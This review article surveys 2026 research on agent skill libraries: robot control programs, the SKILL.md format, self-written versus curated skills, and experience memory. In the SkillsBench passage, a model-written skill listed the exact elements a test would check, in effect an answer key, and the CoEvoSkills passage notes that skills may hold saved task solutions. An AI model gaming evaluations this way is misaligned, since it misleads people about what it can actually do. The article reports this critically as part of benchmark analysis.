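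| Real task, 20 trials per condition | Successes without skill | Successes with skill | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate | 20 | 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift soda can | 13 | 19 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push drawer | 0 | 11 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The token counts include all work until the first successful program or until the budget ran out. The savings are large, but the researchers picked the matching skill for each task, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would find the right one in a big library.

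The same robot also worked on a Rubik's Cube, with GPT-6 Astra choosing the movements and writing down lessons. It failed in the first of three episodes, then solved the cube in 39 minutes in the second and 77 minutes in the third. The second episode's solution needed 5 turns of a face and the third's needed 25. The time per turn fell from 17 minutes in the first episode to 3 in the last. All three episodes took place in one session, so the model could use its memory of earlier attempts as well as the lessons it had written. A person supplied the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene.

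### ReSkill: finding the stage that failed

ReSkill divides each task into stages and tries to change only the part that fails. Each stage specifies which skill to call, which objects are involved, when it may start, what counts as finished and how many retries are allowed. A stage ends in a pass, a fail or an unknown, and the program specifies what to do in each case. The result is unknown when the information a stage needs isn't visible, and this never counts as a success.

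After a batch of simulated runs, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 looks for the earliest stage that went wrong. It then revises the skill used there, or changes the order of the stages or the conditions for moving on. In one task the robot has to put a tape measure, a hammer, a wrench and pliers into matching slots. Sun and colleagues ran successive versions on the same 40 simulated layouts:

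| Version | Change | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Moves the gripper away and looks again if it hides part of a tool | 20 |
| 7 | Chooses new grasp points and reseats tools | 24 |
| 10 | Checks every placement and grasps misplaced tools again | 33 |
| 11 | Stops lowering the pliers on contact | 26 |
| 12 | Presses the pliers down a fixed distance | 27 |
| 13 | Returns to version 10 and adds a tilt measurement | 35 |
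| 14 | Presses on the raised side of a tilted tool | 37 |
| 15 | Reacts to smaller tilts and may press twice | 38 |

Versions 11 and 12 were plausible repairs for the pliers, but they made the whole task less reliable, so ReSkill discarded them. Sun and colleagues could compare success before and after 317 revisions across ten tasks, and only 150 (47%) raised it. The median revision changed three functions in a program that typically has 578.

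ReSkill therefore tests each candidate on the whole task, starting with three layouts and adding more if the results are good enough. It then compares the candidate with the current version on layouts whose records the revising agent can't see. ReSkill freezes the program before deployment, after which the only learned component is SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images.

On ten tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, the programs' average success rose from 30.0% for the first versions to 86.2% for the last, measured on the same eight layouts per task. On other layouts, the retained programs succeeded in 282 of 337 episodes, an average of 83.6% per task. This figure is probably a little high, because some of those episodes were also used to choose which version to keep. Success ranged from 37 of 37 episodes for building a tower to 15 of 36 for organizing a table.

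Sun and colleagues then tried eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. A person first performed each task once by remote control, and the researchers used the recording to rebuild the scene in a simulator, where the agent developed the program. With ten trials per task in each setting, the frozen programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Of the 18 real failures, six came from perception, for example when a reflection hid an object. Eight came from contact, such as a brush losing the block it was sweeping. In the other four, the program moved on to the next stage too early or too late.

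The program's own checks can miss failures, too. Late in development of the tool task, 26 of 202 simulated episodes failed, and in 24 of them the program's checks had passed every stage. ReSkill could detect those 24 only because the simulator checked the final result separately.

### How much code the robot programs share

Sun and colleagues also measured reuse by comparing the functions written for individual tasks, leaving out the shared library. They counted a function as reused verbatim if another task's program had an identical function with the same name, and as rewritten if only the name matched.

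Verbatim copies made up 19% of the 611 functions in the programs for the ten benchmark tasks, and 39% of the 345 functions in the programs for four tasks that the researchers added later. For the later tasks, the agent had more code to copy from, and it began each new task with the existing program whose skills were closest. In the early programs, it rewrote most shared functions.

This is far more reuse than Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found in mathematics, but the copied code includes a lot of routine geometry that every task on the same robot needs, such as calculating which joint angles put the gripper in a given position. The count also doesn't show that copying improved success, because no comparison agent had to start from nothing. In one of the four later tasks, storing a laptop and headphones, at least a third of the functions were verbatim copies. Yet the agent went a long time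 without a full success, because no earlier program could slide a laptop into a slot only about 3 mm wider than the laptop.

### Practice, trials on the robot, and code versus text

ASPIRE and ReSkill learn from tasks that people assign. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, describe RATs, a team of agents that invents its own practice tasks. It scores each candidate task by

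novelty × 4r(1 − r),

where r is the estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. The second factor is 1 when r is 50% and falls to 0.36 when r is 90%, so the team favors tasks it can do about half the time. Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the task's combinations of object and skill, where n is the number of earlier attempts with that combination. An untried combination scores 1, and one with eight attempts scores a third.

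After 50 rounds of practice, RATs solved 43.8% of 600 simulated trials on 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0. Much of this gap comes from the way RATs plans and checks its work. Adding only the practiced skills to CaP-Agent0 raised its score to 32.3%. Skills from randomly chosen practice tasks raised it only to 24.7%, so the choice of practice tasks seems to matter. On a real robot, with two tasks and 40 trials each, the skills raised CaP-Agent0's successes from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

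RAX (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*) learns on the robot that will do the work and stores a program only after it has succeeded on that robot without supervision. Each skill includes records of successful runs and the conditions it needs. Two real robots learned five tabletop tasks and one long household task this way, with no human demonstrations. After a robot hit a cabinet in one session, the agent added a check for free space before every turn of the base. RAX's programs also leave more decisions to the agent than ReSkill's do. When a program meets an unfamiliar situation, it raises an exception called `Unsure`, which returns control to the agent.

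Skill libraries can store code, text or both. *HexaShell* (2026) relies on text that a person reviews, and only three of its 205 skills contain code. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), Xie, Chen and colleagues tested this choice with RoboSkill, whose skills combine written advice with programs. They ran four trials of each of the ten simulated tasks in LIBERO-10, so each figure in the table is based on 40 trials. The table shows the share of trials solved at the first attempt and the average time per trial, including any further attempts.

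| Model | No skill | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5%, 18.5 min | 90.0%, 21.1 min | 92.5%, 16.5 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5%, 94.5 min | 15.0%, 67.1 min | 67.5%, 39.9 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0%, 34.8 min | 90.0%, 16.1 min | 90.0%, 13.0 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0%, 80.9 min | 70.0%, 32.1 min | 67.5%, 30.4 min |

Including code in a skill saved time for all four models. It substantially raised first-attempt success only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse with text alone than with no skill. For the other three, adding code changed first-attempt success by at most one trial in 40. The stronger models could apparently rewrite the code themselves from good advice, though this took longer.

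Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 tasks with real robot arms, with ten trials per task. With the skills, successes rose from 103 to 113 out of 120, and the average successful trial took 19.7 minutes instead of 23.3. However, successes at pulling a string out of a needle fell from seven to five. The skills helped a weaker model more. On six easy tasks with five real trials each, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials by itself and 21 of 30 with Astra's skills.

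### 221 successes in 240 real trials, and the help behind them

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports the strongest real-robot result among these systems. Claude Opus 5.5 developed one program for each of eight tasks, such as inserting a charger into a socket, removing a bottle cap and packing shoes. The ACE-CaP team froze the programs and ran each one 30 times on a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), with no person or language model involved during the run. Average times ranged from 1 to 2.3 minutes. RoboSkill, whose agent keeps reasoning while the robot works, took 9 minutes to press a button even with a saved skill.

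People did help during development. Whenever the agent asked for a demonstration, someone guided the robot's arms through the task by hand while the system recorded video, joint positions and the path of the arms. People also reset the scene up to ten times per task, not counting the demonstrations or their resets.

The team compared several kinds of help on the charger task. Each row below shows the results of one development run followed by 30 real trials of the finished program.

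| Help during development | Successes out of 30 | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 | 5.9 h |
| Advice and video of a person's hands, on request | 22 | 3.8 h |
| Advice and guided-arm demonstrations, on request | 26 | 3.7 h |
| Advice and guided-arm demonstrations, all at the start | 16 | 7.2 h |
| Guided-arm demonstrations, then practice only in simulation | 0 | 3.5 h |
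| Advice, guided-arm demonstrations and simulation, whenever the agent wants them | 30 | 2.6 h |

The program developed in simulation never reached the socket because it couldn't grasp the plug. Simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spots at close range. Programs can transfer from simulation to a real robot, since ReSkill's did and lost only ten successes out of 80. With only one development run per row, the smaller differences in the table could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 0 and 30 successes.

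### What physical tests cost

ReSkill's ten benchmark programs took more than 10,000 simulated episodes to develop. ACE-CaP-0's programs average about 1.6 minutes per run, and at that speed 10,000 real episodes would take one robot more than eleven days of continuous operation. Resets and repairs would add more time, since failed grasps and collisions wear out grippers. Simulators reset automatically, and many copies can run at once.

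Trials take longer when the agent is still writing code. In the experiment by Talwar and colleagues, a small open model running on one workstation completed 30 of 45 real trials (five for each of nine tasks with children's toys). Trials took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes, and a person stood by to pick up fallen objects or press the emergency stop. The software also limited the arm's speed, grip force and range of movement, regardless of the agent's code.

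Real robots also lack a simulator's exact record of where everything ended up, so a person or an automatic judge has to decide whether a trial succeeded. In RoboSkill's real trials, a volunteer decided. Automatic judges are still weak. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the best of 13 AI judges on a test of robot failures had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Where programs fall short of learned policies

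The main alternative to a written program is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Programs do much better on the benchmarks above. The vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 13% on the 60 simulated LIBERO-Pro tasks where ASPIRE scored 72%. ASPIRE had an advantage in this comparison because it debugged its programs on other starting positions of the same altered tasks. But trained policies also do poorly on RoboDojo. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the best of five trained policies averaged 19.3% on 42 simulated tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, which chose movements directly and had no further training for these tasks, averaged 22.5%.

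A learned policy has an advantage over ReSkill and ACE-CaP-0 because one network can attempt any task described to it, while they need hours of development for each new task. ReSkill's typical program is about 11,700 lines long.

Programs also have trouble with continuous contact, where the right movement depends on how an object is sliding or bending at that moment. ReSkill's two worst real-world tasks were sweeping a block into a dustpan, with 4 successes in 10, and passing a block from one arm to the other, with 6 in 10. An agent can only combine the functions it has, and Zhang and colleagues say that functions at the level of "move here" and "close the gripper" limit delicate handling. A network trained on recorded movements doesn't need anyone to describe the motion in code.

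Explicit geometry also makes programs sensitive to measurement errors. ReSkill's program for storing tools succeeded in 41 of 47 simulated episodes with accurate depth measurements, while a related version with less accurate measurements succeeded in 2 of 32. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent should learn to recognize when editing code has stopped helping and train a small policy for that stage instead. ROBO-COP relies on retraining from the start.

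## Agent Skills: written instructions that models produce for themselves

ASPIRE stores its robot skills as pages of advice. Agents that write software or do office work now store skills in a similar form, usually in Agent Skills, a format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025. People still write most of these skills. Several research groups have tested whether models can write useful ones for themselves, and their results seem to conflict at first.

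### The SKILL.md format

Each skill is a folder, and its only required file is SKILL.md. It opens with a short header containing the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for estimating flood risk. The skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gives the exact Python calls for fitting it.

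The agent doesn't read all of this at once. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, describe how it loads a skill in stages:

1. When the agent starts, its harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools) shows the model the name and description of every installed skill.
2. If a description seems to match the task, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the instructions.
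3. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it. The model doesn't have to read the script's code.

This saves a lot of reading. The median SKILL.md file has about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a hundred files would take 120,000. If each name and description takes 50 tokens, the agent starts by reading only 5,000. But it has to choose skills from one-line descriptions, so it may never open a good skill whose description is vague.

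Anyone, including attackers, can publish a skill. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections in spring 2026, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in January. Of the 767,000 they could download, 60% consisted only of a SKILL.md file.

### Skills from experts and skills from the model itself

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and cybersecurity, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. A program checks each result. The benchmark comes with curated skills, which contributors took from public repositories or their own professional experience. Reviewers rejected any skill that contained the answer to a task.

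Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the curated skills, three times per task. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the flood-risk task, success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

The researchers also tested skills that the model wrote for itself on three of the combinations. In one session, the model received the task and its files, with instructions to write a reusable skill but not solve the task. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with only that skill installed.

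| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered 7,308 trajectories. It reported nearly the same gain from curated skills, 16.2 points, but self-written skills made no difference on average. There, the model wrote its skills and solved the task in the same session. The later version split these steps between two sessions and found that self-written skills caused a loss. The split may explain the change, but the models were also different.

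Li and colleagues read individual runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill it had written. This explains why the agents didn't improve, but not why they did worse than with no skill, since an unopened skill can't do much harm. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up the whole run, so the agent never produced an answer.

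Some self-written skills also stated mistakes confidently. For a task about the mass of a 3D-scanned object, the model wrote that the file's units were millimeters, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's check now accepts the millimeter reading too, so this example is weaker than it looked. In the clearest success, the model had listed the exact page elements that the test would inspect, which gave the next session an answer key for that one task rather than really teaching it a skill.

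### Skills made from recorded attempts

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a skill based on an agent's earlier attempts at tasks. The agent first attempted half the tasks in a benchmark. An extractor, which could be the same model as the agent or a different one, read each trajectory and its outcome and noted what had worked or failed. It then merged its notes into a single skill, and the agent attempted the other half with this skill in its instructions.

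The researchers define the utility of a skill as the change in the agent's score:

Δ(E, M, D) = Perf(M | S, Q) − Perf(M | Q).

M is the agent's model, E is the extractor and D is the benchmark. S is the skill that E wrote from M's attempts, and Q is the set of tasks held back for testing. A negative Δ means the skill caused negative transfer.

Take Gemini 3.1 Pro on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. It solved 35.83% of the test tasks without a skill. Five extractors then each wrote a skill from its attempts:

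| Extractor | Score with the skill | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.33% | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.16% | −2.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.33% | +6.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.16% | +5.33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.66% | +5.83 |

The average gain is 2.90 points. All five extractors worked from the same agent's experience, yet two of the skills lowered its score.

The experiment covers every combination of five benchmarks, six agents and five extractors, 150 in all. The skill raised the agent's score in 75% of them and lowered it in 25%. Most losses were small, and the largest was 5.7 points, compared with 14.7 for the largest gain. Each score averages three runs, so many of the changes of a point or two could be noise. Household tasks in ALFWorld had the most losses, 14 in 30 combinations, but none exceeded 3.5 points.

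A model that is good at a task is not always good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on SpreadsheetBench without a skill, but the skills it wrote raised scores the least, by 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 12 points lower on the tasks, wrote the skills that raised scores the most, by 5.9 points.

Useful skills are also hard to recognize by reading them. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is close to chance. When the two skills differed in utility by at least five points, it usually picked the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

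The more useful skills tended to name a specific failure and its remedy. One told the agent to write computed values into spreadsheets because some programs don't calculate the formulas. The less useful skill it was compared with gave general advice about planning. When the researchers told extractors to include concrete failures, specific actions and a list of risky actions to avoid, the skills improved in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. Telling extractors to aim for general qualities such as clarity and completeness lowered the average by 0.59 points.

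### Why a good skill can hurt

Curated skills can also cause negative transfer. Average success fell by up to 7.4 points on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks when agents had them. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed a more complex method than the task needed, or steered the agent away from a better approach it would have taken without them. Others required software that the agent couldn't debug. On the five tasks with the longest skill documentation, skills raised average success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills.

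The effect also depends on the model. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 on ALFWorld, giving them the same advice at three levels of detail. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 37.9% to 42.1% with the medium-detail version. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse with each of the three versions than with no advice, falling from 32.1% to 25.0% with the medium-detail one.

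That drop combines large changes in both directions. The 8-billion-parameter model's success at simply picking up and moving an object fell from 54.3% to 17.1%, while its success at tasks that involve cleaning an object rose from 29.6% to 40.7%. Yu and colleagues saw in the model's trajectories that, without a skill, it often solved tasks with a short, direct series of actions. With the skill, it explored and deliberated more than it needed to.

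### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Skills need maintenance, because tools change and instructions that suit one model may not suit another. The easiest way to maintain them is to ask a model to improve the text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of doing this repeatedly in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. Six models each rewrote expert skills thirty times in a row. They had only the current text and a one-sentence topic, with no tasks, results or judgments to guide them. Each model then worked as an agent using the skills it had rewritten.

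On SkillsBench, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. One of the six models gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite, but all six had lost at least 10 points by the thirtieth. The researchers also used two sets of questions that models answer in a single step with the skill provided. On the logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On the medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% achieved with no skill.

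Guo and colleagues then looked at which parts of the skills had disappeared. They asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone. They split the expert-written skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and had another model count how many of the ten self-written skills contained each item. This count separates items the model would have written anyway, which appear in all ten, from items only the expert supplied, which appear in none.

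After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert items found in all ten self-written skills survived, compared with only 23.1% of those found in none. Lost items rarely came back. On SkillsBench, by the thirtieth rewrite, the models had restored only 6% of the items they lost in the first. Using a different model for the rewriting might not help much, because the six models had largely the same gaps. More than a quarter of the items in the SkillsBench skills appeared in none of the six models' self-written skills.

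To test whether these losses caused the drop in performance, the researchers put lost items back into the rewritten skills:

| Version of the skill | Average success on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| Lost items restored, only those the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1% |
| Lost items restored, only those the model never wrote itself | 34.5% |
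| All lost items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as many as restoring the others. Restoring everything recovered little more, so the amount of text doesn't explain the recovery.

This finding led to a method called SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's wording unchanged but marks every item in it that appears in none of the model's ten self-written skills. It also adds a note that the agent should carry those items into its plan unchanged. Success on SkillsBench rose for all six models, by 4.8 points on average, though much of that average comes from one model that gained 12.6 points. Four of the six gains amount to three tasks or fewer, since each task is worth 1.1 points.

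### What the model had to work with

Models wrote harmful skills in the first set of experiments, wrote mostly useful ones in the second, and ruined good ones in the third. These results may look contradictory because the experiments differed in what the model had to work with and in what the researchers compared the skill with.

| What the model had when writing | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
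| The task, its files and the model's own knowledge | no skill | 8 to 12 points worse |
| Recorded attempts and their outcomes | no skill | better in 75% of combinations |
| An expert's skill, rewritten thirty times | the expert's skill | 15 points worse |

A skill that a model writes from its own knowledge adds little, because the model would mostly come up with the same advice in its next session anyway, and any mistake in the skill can do harm. A model that rewrites an expert's text has no new information either, so at best it preserves what is there. On the logic and medical questions, where Guo and colleagues also tested the models without a skill, the models scored about the same with a skill that had been rewritten thirty times as with none. The loss of 15 points therefore doesn't mean that the rewritten skill is worse than no skill.

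Recorded attempts contain information the model may not already have, such as the fact that a particular program leaves formulas uncalculated. But the attempts need to include some successes. Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts given to the extractor on three benchmarks, and skills made only from failures consistently performed worst.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments used different models and mostly different tasks. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the feedback and keep the tasks the same.

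### What tests and feedback add

EvoSkill, a system by Alzubi and colleagues, keeps a skill only if it raises the agent's score on held-out questions. In each round, an agent answers training questions. A second agent compares the failures with the correct answers, looks at which earlier proposals worked, and suggests a new skill or a change to an old one. A third agent writes the skill folder. EvoSkill keeps a small group of the best versions, and once the group is full, a new version must outscore the weakest member to enter.

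The researchers tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on OfficeQA, which has 246 questions about decades of US Treasury bulletins. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 60.6% to 65.8% with 24 training questions, and to 67.9% when they combined skills from separate runs. One of the skills made the agent check that it hadn't read a number from a neighboring cell in a table. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. One skill from that experiment required the agent to keep searching and check several sources before answering. It also raised accuracy on another web-search benchmark from 43.5% to 48.8%.

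These results are encouraging but uncertain. Each OfficeQA configuration ran only once, and its selection step used 17 questions, so one answer could change a candidate's score by almost six points. The gain on the second search benchmark is about seven questions out of 128. EvoSkill also needs questions with known answers, which many users don't have.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, tried to get by with less. Their system works on one SkillsBench task at a time:

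1. A generator writes a skill from the task and some background documents, then runs it.
2. A verifier, which is a separate session of the same model, writes tests for the output. It sees the task and the output files but not the skill or the generator's reasoning.
3. If a test fails, the verifier explains the failure and the generator revises the skill.
4. When the output passes all these tests, the system runs the benchmark's real tests, which return only a pass or a fail.
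5. After a fail, the verifier has to write harder tests, and the cycle continues. The system can run the real tests up to five times.

These skills raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 30.6% to 71.1%. The rate was 53.5% with curated skills, 34.1% with skills that the model drafted and tested by itself using Anthropic's instructions for writing skills, and 32.0% with skills written in one pass.

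Without its verifier, CoEvoSkills scored 41.1%, slightly below the 42.4% scored by an agent with the background documents and no skill. The documents alone account for about 12 of the 40 points gained, and the skills added to that gain only when the verifier checked them for faults.

CoEvoSkills developed and scored its skills on the same tasks, so its comparison doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that agents can write better skills than people. The system used results from the real tests to determine when to stop, and a skill tuned to one task can contain much of that task's solution. The curated skills had to pass a check for this problem. Six other models also gained 35 to 44 points from the skills that Opus 4.6 had developed. Because these gains were measured on the same tasks too, they could come from reusable procedures or from saved solutions.

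As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that curated skills lowered success on natural science tasks, which they attribute to a mismatch between how people and models work. In the current version of SkillsBench, however, natural science gains more from curated skills than any other area, at 28.8 points. The earlier drop may have come from the single model they tested or from the older set of tasks.

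Rewriting skills worked for Yu and colleagues because it used feedback. A stronger model analyzed a small model's failures and rewrote its general skills, keeping a new version only if the small model then did better. A similar search improved the skills for each type of task. The original skills had made Qwen3-8B worse, but with the rewritten ones it reached 57.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 32.1% without any skills.

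### Using a skill is not the same as benefiting from it

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frequent use is a sign that a skill library is working. The test had 166 tasks in 20 families. The eight or nine tasks in a family share a workflow, such as reading a document, calculating something and filling in a spreadsheet, but have different settings. The agent starts each family with an empty library. After every task, it sees a description of what it got wrong and may add, revise or delete skills.

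| Model | Tasks in which it used a skill | Success without skills | Success with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 28.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 85% | 52.4% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex used skills most often and had the largest drop in performance. No agent can use a skill on the first task of a family, but GPT-5.3-Codex used one on 141 of the remaining 146 tasks. Across the 11 models, the correlation between skill use and performance gain is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

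The number of skills is also a poor sign of success. Opus 4.6 wrote about one skill per family and kept improving it, while Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five per family, used them on 12% of tasks and solved one task fewer than it did without them. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models tended to write many separate skills without combining what they had learned, and that some skills reinforced an earlier mistake. Feedback alone is therefore not enough. All the models in this experiment found out what they had got wrong, but SkillFlow doesn't require a revised skill to pass a test before the agent uses it again.

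Public skills are used in conditions even further from those in which curated skills did well. SWE-Skills-Bench tested public skills on software engineering, and Li's survey reports that many of them did not improve the agent's performance. The quality of public skills may partly explain this. SkillsBench rated them 6.2 on average, compared with 10.1 for the skills in its own benchmark, on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples.

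Most experiments also give the agent a skill that someone has already matched to the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which the agent chooses from whatever skills its user has installed, with or without memories of earlier work. The published material so far covers the design and the first tasks, in materials science and biology, but includes no results.

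## Experience memory over many rounds: growth, retrieval and repeated errors

Most of the skills described so far went through only a few updates. An agent in regular use keeps adding to its memory, and many new entries come from attempts that older entries guided. A mistake in an old entry can therefore turn up again in newer ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Memory, Worse Agents* by running agents through ten rounds of tasks. On average, agents did best when they kept the records of their attempts but threw away every rule they had drawn from those records.

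### Reflexion and ExpeL

Two older designs, Reflexion and ExpeL, serve as comparisons, and neither changes the model's weights. In Reflexion (2023), which was also a baseline for Voyager, the model writes a note after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. ExpeL (2024) compares successes and failures from many tasks and builds a list of general rules, which the model can later edit or vote down. On a new task, the agent receives these rules along with successful trajectories from similar tasks.

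Both store a model's interpretation of what happened. A trajectory may show that the agent opened a drawer and found it empty. A rule such as "drawers are usually empty" generalizes from that observation and may be false. Wang and colleagues call any such inference an abstraction, whether it is a rule, a summary or a skill.

### How a deleted error can return

The worry is a cycle that Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. A wrong rule shapes an attempt, the system records the attempt, and a model later draws a new rule from the record that repeats the error. Here is an invented example with household tasks like those in ALFWorld:

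1. An agent looks for a mug and finds it in a cabinet. The system stores the rule "Search the cabinets and drawers first."
2. The next task is to heat an egg. The description of the room already lists a microwave, but the agent follows the rule and opens every cabinet and drawer before going to it. It still finishes within the step limit, so the system records a success.
3. A model reads this trajectory and writes a new rule: "Before heating food, check the cabinets and drawers."
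4. A developer notices the first rule and deletes it. The second rule remains. If the developer deletes that one too, a model can derive it again from the trajectory.

A verifier that checks only the outcome won't catch this error, because the egg did get hot. The problem also differs from the rewriting without feedback in the previous section, where models mostly lost correct details.

### Keeping the record and discarding the rule

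Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores only trajectories and their outcomes. Before each task, the system retrieves up to five relevant trajectories. It then either shows them to the agent unchanged, extracts action patterns from successes, writes a plan based on successes, or writes warnings based on failures. After the task, it deletes any text it wrote.

To choose among these modes, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode the score

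r̄ + 0.5 · √(ln N / n),

where r̄ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, N is the number of tasks and n is how many of them used this mode. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus a small penalty if the mode required an extra call to the model. The second term favors modes that the system has rarely tried.

The paper works through a constructed example in which an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Writing warnings scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, ahead of writing a plan at 0.84. The model then reads three failures and one success and writes three warnings, telling the agent not to try to heat something it isn't holding, not to put the egg on the table before heating it, and not to search the cabinets for a microwave already in view. The agent finishes in six steps, and the system saves the trajectory but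 discards the warnings.

This doesn't break the cycle completely, because temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and errors can pass through its trajectories into later advice. But no rule stays in memory for the agent to retrieve directly.

### Ten rounds on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online store) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text form). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three runs. "Rules" means all stored abstractions.

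| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Trajectories | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
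| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

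Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, Reflexion beat it by less than a point on ALFWorld, and storing both trajectories and rules beat it by about two points on ScienceWorld. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

ExpeL did worse than no memory in three settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, its success rate was 7.2%, compared with 29.3% without memory. Yet it raised Gemma's rate on the same tasks from 72.7% to 96.7%, so the harm depends heavily on which model uses ExpeL's rules.

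Adding rules to a memory of trajectories lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%. The loss was largest for Llama on ScienceWorld. There, the agent with both rules and trajectories made about 1.2 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 for the agent with trajectories alone, so it may have been giving up early.

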